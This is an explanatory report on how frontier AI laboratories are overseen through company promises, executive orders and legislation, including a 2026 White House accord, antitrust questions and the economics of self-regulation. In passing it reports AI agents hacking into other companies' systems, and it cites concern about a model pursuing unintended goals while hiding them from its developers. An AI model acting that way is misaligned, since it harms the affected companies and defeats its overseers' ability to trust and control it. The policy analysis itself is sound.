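# Self-regulation, executive orders and legislation in the oversight of frontier AI laboratories

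## The laboratories, the three instruments and how to compare them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write software, answer questions in most fields of knowledge and, increasingly, carry out long computer tasks on their own. The private companies that build nearly all of them are called frontier developers or, informally, labs. The best known in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, whose AI arm many sources still call xAI. Governments also do some AI research, and the US government does its research partly at the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

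Oversight of frontier AI laboratories can rest on company promises, presidential orders or legislation. The choice between them became pressing in 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents (models that act on their own) had hacked into other companies' systems, as the Hindustan Times recounted in *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). President Donald Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, thinks technology billionaires cannot reliably do so, the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

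### What a lab does, and when

A developer gathers an enormous quantity of text, code and images and trains a model on it for weeks or months in a data centre full of specialised chips. This produces a file of numbers called the model's weights. Staff then train the model further to follow instructions, test it and use it inside the company. If they are satisfied, they release it, either as an online service or as a file of weights that anyone may download. A rule can apply at any of these stages, and the choice of stage matters a good deal.

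Training a model creates a risk of theft that remains even if the company later stops using it. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, made this point in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. A company can end the danger from use by withdrawing its online service or telling its staff to stop using the model, but the weights still exist, and a thief who copies them has the model.

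Internal use means that employees, or AI agents working for them, run the model on the company's own business. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, starts from the expectation that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that build them. One of the risks it describes is a model that pursues goals its makers never intended and hides this from them. Heavy internal use had begun by 2026, when METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) described AI agents doing significant engineering work at AI companies. METR therefore prefers periodic risk assessments of the whole company to the current standard of assessing a single model at its public release.

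Public release gives outsiders access to the model. It is also the stage that voters and lawmakers can see, which helps explain why so many rules begin there. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) traces this habit to the regulation of ordinary products, which are developed first and used later, with legal duties starting when they reach the market. That approach suits cars, which endanger few people before they leave the factory, but a frontier model may have been editing its developer's code for months before release. The paper also finds research exemptions with unclear boundaries, and compliance tests that stay fixed while the internal system keeps changing.

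Executive Order 14409, Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models, is also tied to release. Its text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets developers offer the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. Different wording can narrow the gap in coverage of internal use. In most of the texts that *AI Behind Closed Doors* examines, "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release, and some definitions explicitly include internal use. "Release" is much harder to read that way.

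### Corporate labs and national laboratories

Shareholders own a corporate lab, investors and customers fund it, and its chief executive answers to a board of directors. The US government owns the national laboratories, such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. Congress provides most of their funding, and contractors run most of them for the Department of Energy, whose secretary answers to the president.

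A president who wants a national laboratory to change its practice can instruct the Energy Secretary, who can act through the laboratory's operating contract, but changing Anthropic's practice requires the company's consent or a legal power that applies to it. Much of the argument over executive orders on AI stems from this difference.

### Promise, order, statute

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make. Self-regulation is an arrangement in which the companies in an industry write the rules, check compliance, or do both. American distillers kept advertisements for spirits off the radio from 1936 and off television from 1948 under their own trade code. In 1996 Seagram ran a whisky advertisement on a Texas television station. No law forbade it, and within months the distillers' trade association dropped the ban for everybody, after it had held for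 about half a century.

An executive order is a written directive from the president to the executive branch. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, explains that neither the Constitution nor any statute gives a general definition. An order has the force of law only if it rests on a power the president already has, either under Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the powers of the presidency, or under a statute. In July 1948 Harry Truman ordered equal treatment in the armed forces without regard to race. The Conference Board's *Types of Presidential Actions* notes that he could do so because the Constitution makes the president Commander in Chief. The same order addressed to private employers would have needed another source of power.

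A statute is a law passed by a legislature, such as Congress, a state assembly or the British Parliament, and a European Union regulation serves the same purpose. A statute can bind people who never agreed to it. For example, Congress provided for federal safety standards in the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 and forbade carmakers to sell new cars that did not meet them.

Congress left the seat belt standards to the executive branch. Statutes commonly set an aim and a duty and leave an agency to fill in the detail. Lawyers call the agency's power to do this delegated authority. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*, perhaps the main reason for the practice is that agencies have technical expertise that legislators lack. The agency can act only within the limits of the statute, and a court can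 strike down a rule that exceeds them.

The agency makes the rule in a fixed sequence of steps, most of which come from the Administrative Procedure Act. It drafts a text, which a White House office reviews if the rule is significant. The agency then publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, names the statute it relies on and invites anyone to comment. The Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) gives 30 to 60 days as the general range for comments, with 180 days or more for complex rules. Officials must base their decision on the evidence and arguments in the record, not on the number of comments for or against the rule.

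The agency publishes the final rule with its reasons, and the rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later. It then binds everyone "to the same extent as a congressional statute", according to a federal appeals court quoted by the Congressional Research Service. An agency can skip the comment stage in an emergency if it shows good cause.

Repealing a rule takes the same steps as making one. In 1981 the federal road-safety agency scrapped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Two years later the Supreme Court held that the agency had not given adequate reasons and sent the matter back. Congress can act more quickly. It can overturn a rule by a joint resolution, which needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, or it can deny the agency money to enforce the rule.

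### Five questions and an invented rule

Self-regulation, executive orders and legislation differ in practice in whom they bind, what they require, who checks compliance, what happens after a breach and who can undo them.

A company could promise on its website to "test every model before release". An executive order with the same aim might direct the Commerce Department to test any model that a developer submits, and require every agency to buy only tested models. A statute might forbid large developers from releasing a model that has not passed a test, and direct an agency to write that test.

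| | Promise | Executive order | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | The company that made it, as a matter of reputation | Federal agencies, and developers only if they want federal customers | Every developer that fits the legal definition, willing or not |
| What must they do? | Whatever the company means by "test" | Agencies must offer the test and buy only models that have taken it | Developers must pass the agency's test before release |
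| Who checks? | The company, or an auditor it hires | Agency heads and the White House | The agency, using powers of inspection in the statute |
| What follows a breach? | Bad publicity, and in some cases a claim that the company deceived its customers | Discipline for the official, a lost sale for the developer | A fine, or a court order that stops the release |
| Who can undo it? | The company, at any time | This president or a later one; a court; usually Congress | Congress, by a new law; a court that finds it unconstitutional |

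Newcomers tend to misread the middle column, on executive orders, because an order sounds like a command to the industry. Richards gives an example that shows how an order can reach companies through the government's purchases and how briefly it may last. In 1992 George H. W. Bush required most federal contracts to include a clause obliging the contractor to post a notice telling employees that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton's revocation in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked the younger Bush's order in 2009. Congress can stop such a cycle by writing an order's terms into a statute, as it did with a series of sanctions orders against Russia. A president who wants to lift those sanctions must now follow the procedure in the statute.

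A statute is still not the better instrument in every case. The invented rule applies only from release, so none of its three versions, including the statute, covers training or internal use. A statute without inspectors may also achieve less than a promise that a company keeps. The five questions leave out speed, which is the best argument for promises and orders. A company can publish a commitment in an afternoon, while Congress may take years to pass a bill and the agency then needs months more to write the rule.

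### The position in December 2026

The federal government relies mainly on the faster instruments, executive orders and voluntary commitments. Its two most recent ones for frontier developers are Executive Order 14409 and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment by six companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as voluntary oversight that stops short of formal licensing. At the Accord's unveiling, the vice president praised the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). Some states and the European Union have passed statutes.

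AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that the Republican majority in Congress concentrated on promoting AI and declined to pass restrictive legislation. Democrats take over in January 2027 with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). These majorities give them control of committees and the power to issue subpoenas, but they can't pass laws freely, since most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a veto by Trump takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes.

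Lawmakers have not agreed on what they want from AI legislation. The Associated Press reported on 4 December that the leading proposals included mandatory incident reporting and continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, but that there was no agreement on whether a federal law should override state laws. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan bills but calls their scope and timing uncertain.

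Official vocabulary has changed too. In late September Trump ordered departments to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, the new term covers the same technologies as the old one for now. Researchers, however, use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities. CNA's October report *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* uses a longer name, with the initials CAISSI, for the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

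The main events since July 2023, with the dates of the executive orders as the Congressional Research Service gives them:

- **21 July 2023:** Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
- **30 October 2023:** President Joe Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- **1 August 2024:** The European Union's AI Act enters into force.
- **20 January 2025:** Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110.
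- **29 September 2025:** California's governor signs SB 53, a state law on frontier developers.
- **2 June 2026:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- **29 September 2026:** Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- **3 November 2026:** Democrats win majorities in both chambers of Congress.
- **3 December 2026:** The Accord's signatories agree to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

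## Voluntary commitments and what makes a promise binding

Some forms of self-regulation are much more binding than others. An AI company that publishes its own safety rules can rewrite them at any time, while a stockbroker who breaks the rules of their industry body can be barred from the trade.

### Four forms of self-regulation

The loosest form of voluntary commitment is a single company's safety framework, a document setting out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published an early one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company that writes a framework also decides whether a model has reached a threshold, and it can change the text. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

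In a joint industry pledge, several companies make the same promise. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023, and in March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. If one member holds information back, the others can complain or stop sharing with it, but they can't stop it from selling its models.

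Sometimes government officials negotiate the text of a pledge, host the signing and announce the result. This creates no legal duty, but a company that later backs out will annoy the people who award federal contracts and enforce federal law, which gives it a reason to stay in.

A self-regulatory organisation has power over its members. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit, oversees American brokerage firms. With narrow exceptions, federal law requires brokerages that deal with the public to belong to such an organisation, which in practice means FINRA. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms' books and brings disciplinary cases that can end in a fine, suspension or expulsion. In June 2021 it ordered Robinhood, a share-trading app, to pay a $57 million fine and about $12.6 million to customers, partly because the firm had given them false and misleading information.

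The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the public regulator of the US securities markets, oversees FINRA. It must approve most changes to FINRA's rules and can amend them itself. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel one brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges doubted that a private body could hold so much power without a government agency to check it.

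Frontier developers could copy FINRA's rulebook and disciplinary panels, but not the statute that requires brokers to join. Without such a statute, a developer that disliked a fine could leave the self-regulatory body and stay in business.

### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first voluntary AI commitments to the White House in July 2023. They promised to have their own staff and outsiders test new models before release, to protect unreleased weights from theft, to share information about risks and to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined in September. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering much the same subjects took effect, and Congress has not passed a law to replace them.

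At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies from several continents signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. These were more exact, in that each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would define the level of severe risk that the company considered intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. A whole group of companies had now promised to have the kind of framework that individual companies had introduced on their own, but each still chose its own thresholds. Researchers have since scored companies on their voluntary commitments, with uneven results.

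### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six executives who signed the Accord with Trump in September: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting without signing, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Both companies had signed the 2023 voluntary commitments.

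The commitments fill a single page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the wording, which provides for four layers of control at each company:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and adds that models must not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
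2. **An internal checking team.** Its members make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. **An independent committee of the board of directors.** The committee oversees the whole arrangement, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and sees that the company deals with the problems they find.

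Large companies control their accounts in much the same way, with finance staff, internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee of the board. But for companies listed on US stock exchanges, a statute requires an independent audit committee, and a public body inspects the accounting firms.

The clause on hacking followed the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. By then, Mascellino notes, Anthropic had reported four incidents and Meta had disclosed one. The Accord's first layer applies during training as well as deployment, so the Accord covers more of a model's life cycle than the provisions of Executive Order 14409 that depend on a model's release.

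The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law "over time". They set no dates. The White House announced some after officials met the companies on 3 December, and CNA and Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, both quote its statement:

- **By 31 December 2026:** each company forms its internal team, hires an external auditor and announces "a roadmap and timeline" for the technical controls.
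- **By 31 January 2027:** each company has minimum standards for its internal controls in place. Each will also "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

For the controls, the December deadline requires only a plan. The auditors also arrive a month before the minimum standards are due, so they may have to begin work without agreed criteria.

The Accord does poorly on the five questions in the previous section. It binds only the six companies that signed, although its opening words refer to "every company". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) points out that far more businesses deploy AI models than train them, and it is unclear whether any of the deployers will adopt the four layers.

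The signatories' obligations depend on words such as "robust" and "independent", which the text does not define. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no single testing method and no government-appointed auditor. The promise to hire an auditor by a given date is much easier to check than the promise of robust controls.

Everyone who checks compliance is someone the company employs, hires or puts on its board. Trump has talked about a committee of about ten to "watch over the whole enterprise", and a task force of federal officials now discusses progress with the companies, but the Accord gives neither the power to inspect them.

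The Accord sets no penalty for a breach, and any signatory can withdraw. Trump called it "morally binding", a phrase that Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) connects with the absence of any formal enforcement mechanism. His signature does not make the Accord an executive order, and it does not bind later presidents.

### Arguments over the Accord

Zuckerberg made the fullest case for signing the Accord. According to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), he said the purpose was to "give the American people and our customers confidence" that the technology works as its makers intend. He called the Accord a start that the whole industry could accept. That acceptance has some value, since the six companies disagree about how dangerous AI is, and Congress was still considering a bill with similar contents when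 they signed.

AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* quotes Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, who saw a balance between regulation and the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety. It also quotes Amodei, who was more guarded. He said at the White House that the risks were "very real" and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

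Critics think the companies gave up very little. AI Central's blog post *Incumbent Advantage* argues that every signatory already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, and that the Accord asks for less than the companies had publicly demanded that same month. AP reported more cautiously that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had promised to. The blog post also complains that the 308-word text relies on "should" and has no deadlines. The December dates have partly answered this, and the text does end by stating plainly that the companies "are committed to doing this".

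The same blog accuses the companies of writing future law to suit themselves. If Congress copied the four layers into a statute, the signatories would already comply, while smaller rivals and developers of freely downloadable models would have to build all four. That danger depends on how Congress writes the law, which could, for instance, apply only to the largest developers or require more than the signatories do now.

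Other critics object to relying on promises at all. Robin Jia, a computer scientist also at Southern California, pointed to the hacking incidents and warned that the consequences would grow as models improve. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told AP that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

The most practical criticism comes from Avani Desai, chief executive of Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' AI controls for a fee and could gain business from stricter rules about who may audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the Accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could therefore help design a developer's controls, agree to test only some of them and issue a favourable report, and that developer would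 have kept the same promise as one that submitted to a thorough examination.

Desai has a commercial interest, but she may still be right about the text. The signatories could close the gap without waiting for Congress by agreeing on minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of an auditor's other business with the company, and a published account of what the audit left out.

### How a promise can acquire legal force

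A regulator, a customer, an investor or an injured stranger may be able to use a company's public promise in court, but each needs something more than the promise itself.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". To prove deception, it must show that a statement or omission is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can obtain an order forbidding the company to repeat it. The company then faces penalties if it breaches the order.

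Facebook told users they could keep their information private, but the FTC alleged that the company had repeatedly let others see it. Facebook accepted an FTC order in 2012. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle FTC allegations that it had violated that order.

Under this test, the Accord's specific commitments would be easier to enforce than its vague ones. If a company falsely claimed to have hired an independent auditor, the FTC could cite that statement, but a claim to have "robust" controls is harder to disprove. Zuckerberg's remark about customers' confidence could help the FTC because it suggests that the companies expect buyers to care. Baker Botts reports that the FTC opened an inquiry into several AI companies in 2026 that covers possible deception.

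Contract law gives rights to the parties to a bargain. A public pledge is not normally a contract, because nobody gives the company anything in return. Courts do sometimes enforce a bare promise if a person reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result, but few members of the public could show that they had relied on the Accord.

A large customer can make a developer's promise binding by writing it into their purchase agreement. A hospital that buys access to a model could insist on a yearly outside audit, with a right to cancel and claim damages if the developer skips it. The hospital's patients would usually have no right to enforce that clause, and neither would a customer whose own agreement lacks one.

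Under securities law, if a company knowingly or recklessly misleads investors about something important to the value of its shares, the SEC can bring a case and investors who lost money can sue. In 2010 an explosion at a West Virginia coal mine owned by Massey Energy killed 29 miners. Shareholders sued, alleging that the company had misled them about its safety record, and the case settled for $265 million. Investors in an AI developer could bring the same kind of claim after a serious accident if the company had told them about audits that never took place, though judges tend to dismiss claims based on a company's vaguely optimistic statements.

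Formal disclosures would give investors more to rely on. According to Crowell & Moring, an advisory committee of investors recommended in 2025 that the SEC require companies to disclose how their boards oversee the use of AI. Such a rule would make a company with a board committee like the Accord's describe the committee's work in documents for which securities law already sets penalties.

A company can be liable for negligence even if it promised nothing. An injured person must show that the company owed them a duty of reasonable care, failed to meet it and so caused the harm. A court may consider what others in the trade do when deciding what reasonable care requires. In a 1982 case about a tenant badly cut by a shattered glass bath door, New York's highest court held that the jury could consider landlords' common practice of fitting shatterproof glass.

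If external audits became normal among frontier developers, a victim could cite that practice as evidence that a developer that had never hired an auditor was negligent. But six companies are weak evidence of an industry custom, and the victim would still have to show that an audit would probably have prevented the injury. A developer's own safety framework could also be used as evidence, although courts do not usually treat a company's internal rules as the legal standard. If they did, a company could lower its legal risk by promising less.

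Following the custom does not guarantee protection from liability either. In 1928 two tugs lost their barges in a gale off the New Jersey coast. Neither tug had a working radio that could have picked up the storm warnings, and tug owners did not generally supply radios. Judge Learned Hand still held the owner liable in 1932, reasoning that a whole trade can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A signatory with all four layers in place could lose on the same reasoning if the layers were plainly inadequate.

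### What antitrust law allows rivals to agree

Promises that companies make jointly carry a legal risk that a company's own framework does not. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, are illegal *per se*, which means courts condemn them without considering any benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

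Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts could see a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output, a practice they condemn outright. It contrasts this with an agreement to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable, which looks much safer.

An agreement between competitors may break antitrust law even if its motive is good. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price for a job, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978, holding that the argument that competition itself is dangerous should be made to Congress.

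AI developers faced this problem in September 2026. On the 12th, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposing three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside each company, with access much like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common limits. For example, a model that could break into software by itself might have to pass certain safety tests before its developer went further. The limits might also cover computing power or the use of AI to improve AI. The third step was worldwide coordination. Anthropic promised to take the first step, which it could do alone, but the common limits require its rivals to agree.

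The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei the same day. Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement that will leave subscribers with less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down.

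The plaintiffs will need to show an actual agreement, and praise for a rival's essay may not be enough. Their complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several labs described intense pressure not to slow down alone and asked the government to support a global effort.

Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes how AI companies asked both Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown.

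Both requests drew criticism. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, since the combination could shield them from new competitors. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also reports that Aidan Gomez, co-founder of Cohere, objected to a few large companies, with which his smaller AI company competes, writing the rules under a waiver. Even OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, which OpenAI had already been doing for several weeks.

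Lehane's view has official support as far as technical information goes. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that companies could generally share details of cyber threats, such as the signature of an attack, without antitrust trouble. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that the same could apply to warnings about model vulnerabilities or reports of incidents. Release dates, spending on training and the speed of development are much closer to the information that competitors should keep from each other. The Accord's regular meetings on standards could involve either kind of information, and Crowell & Moring warn that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

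Companies that want more certainty can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter stating whether the department intends to challenge it. The department and the FTC are also updating their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). When the Chamber, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts about AI safety in November, most opposed a special exemption but thought guidance would help. One panellist in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) preferred direct regulation of AI to either an exemption or guidance.

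Guidance describes how an agency plans to use its own powers, but customers can still sue, and those who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some relief for joint research. Courts apply the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government in advance are liable only for single damages. Holland & Knight think the Act would only partly protect a pacing agreement.

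White House encouragement would not protect the companies either. In the 1930s major oil companies bought up surplus petrol to support its price, and later argued that federal officials had known about the scheme and approved it. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that officials could not grant immunity that Congress had not authorised.

In 1975 the Supreme Court let stock exchanges fix their members' commission rates despite antitrust law, because Congress had given the SEC power to review those rates. AI developers that want to agree on a slower pace of development could ask Congress for a similar exemption, with an agency reviewing their agreement. Congress could also set the limits itself by law, and the companies would then need no agreement with their rivals.

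## Whether self-regulation works

Antitrust law may allow rivals to agree on safety measures, but it can't make them do what they agreed. Supporters of self-regulation think that developers will mostly do it anyway. Their argument has three premises:

1. Developers know more about their models than anyone else does.
2. They can change their rules faster than a legislature can change a law.
3. They lose money when a model causes an accident, so their interest matches the public's.

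If all three hold, developers have both the means and the motive to write good rules, and a regulator would mostly add delay.

### Knowledge, speed and self-interest

A developer's staff train the model, see the versions that fail and keep the records, while outsiders usually see only the finished product. The staff know most about the model's dangers but may also have the strongest reasons to play them down. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, describes how this could happen under Anthropic's earlier safety framework. If the company declared that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, it had to adopt expensive safeguards or even pause, which gave it a reason not to make the declaration.

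Developers also know less than the first premise suggests. Anthropic (2026) said in February that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The results did not prove that the risk was high either, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished.

A government agency would know even less than the developers and would depend on them for data, as defenders of self-regulation can argue. Tax inspectors also know less about a business than its accountants do, but they manage by requiring access to the books. The developers' knowledge is a good reason to involve them in writing and testing the rules, but a much weaker reason to let them judge the results alone.

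The second premise, on speed, is the easiest to confirm. Anthropic (2026) lists four versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between 24 February and 26 May 2026. One clarified a definition that readers had found ambiguous less than six weeks earlier, and Congress could hardly amend a law that quickly.

A company can loosen a rule just as quickly, though, and it will be most tempted to when the rule is about to hurt its business. The usual defence is that rigid rules can also be bad for safety. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline. It said the extra time had improved the tests, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. This may well have been sensible, but Anthropic was relaxing a deadline it had itself missed. A legislature could get some of the same flexibility by letting an agency set the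 interval.

As for the third premise, a developer can lose customers, staff and money after an accident. But it can't lose more than it is worth, and a serious accident could do the public far more damage than that. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that the harm from a failure often falls on a whole industry. If one lab's model caused a disaster, voters might turn against all the labs. The careless lab's rivals would then bear part of the loss, even if they had been careful.

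This shared loss also gives companies a reason to police one another. Whether that reason is strong enough depends on how much a company can gain by cutting corners.

### A safeguard in a market of two companies

Suppose, using invented numbers, that companies A and B each earn $100 million a year and are considering a safeguard that costs $20 million and delays the product. If only one of them skips it, that company launches first and takes $30 million of sales from the other. Each company that skips it also raises the chance of an accident that would damage the reputation of both, which adds $15 million to the expected loss of each (the size of the loss multiplied by its probability).

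| Profit in $ million | B installs the safeguard | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **A installs the safeguard** | A 80, B 80 | A 35, B 115 |
| **A skips it** | A 115, B 35 | A 70, B 70 |

If A installs the safeguard and B skips it, A earns 100 − 20 − 30 − 15 = 35, and B earns 100 + 30 − 15 = 115.

A does better by skipping the safeguard whatever B does. A earns 115 instead of 80 if B installs it, and 70 instead of 35 if B does not. B faces the same choice, so both companies skip the safeguard and earn 70 each, although each would have earned 80 if both had installed it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when neither company is reckless.

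Skipping the safeguard is worth $35 million to each company, so a penalty works if its expected cost is higher than that. If a regulator fines every company that skips it $50 million, a company that skips it alone earns $65 million, less than the $80 million it would earn by installing it, so both companies install it. But if the regulator catches only half the offenders, the expected cost of the same fine is $25 million, and skipping pays again. The regulator then has to raise the fine above $70 million or hire more inspectors.

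Customer demand can also keep the safeguard in place without a regulator. Suppose banks and hospitals insist on it, so that a company that is alone in skipping it loses $10 million of sales to its rival instead of gaining $30 million. That company then earns $75 million (100 − 10 − 15), less than the $80 million it would earn by installing the safeguard. Such demand is more likely for a feature that buyers can see than for protection against the theft of model weights, which they can't easily check.

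Repeated dealings may help too. If A skips the safeguard this year, B can respond by skipping it every year after. A gains $35 million once, then loses $10 million a year because it earns $70 million instead of $80 million. If the dealings have no known end date, A will keep the safeguard only if it values a dollar of next year's profit at about 78 cents or more today. A company that expects the next two years to decide the race may value later profits at much less. B must also be able to see what A is doing, which is hard if A uses the model only inside the company.

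The table covers only the two companies. Suppose another safeguard costs each company $50 million and would spare the public $400 million in expected harm. Even if A and B cooperated perfectly, they would reject it, since each would earn 50 with it and 70 without it.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster also damaged chemical companies that had nothing to do with the plant. In the United States the share of people with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Jennifer Nash found that trade associations' environmental codes emerge in industries that the public considers untrustworthy or unsafe.

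In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association introduced a code, Responsible Care, that every member had to adopt. The code contained more than 100 management practices but no targets for emissions. A company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by redesigning a factory or by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed its own progress, and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

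King and Lenox's 2000 study, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used the programme to test two theories. Some scholars thought that embarrassment in front of other executives, new shared values and the exchange of good practice would improve members' behaviour without formal penalties. Many economists expected polluters to join to improve their reputation and then do very little.

Federal law required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals, so the researchers did not have to rely on the companies' self-assessments under the code. They collected reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the amount they would expect for its size and type of business. About 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990, and 160 by 1996.

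Members were dirtier than comparable firms at the start and, in the main estimates, improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between individual firms, so they were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not made members improve faster.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990 non-members improved faster than before, but members did not. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards the companies outside it. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. The code covered accidents and workers' safety as well as emissions.

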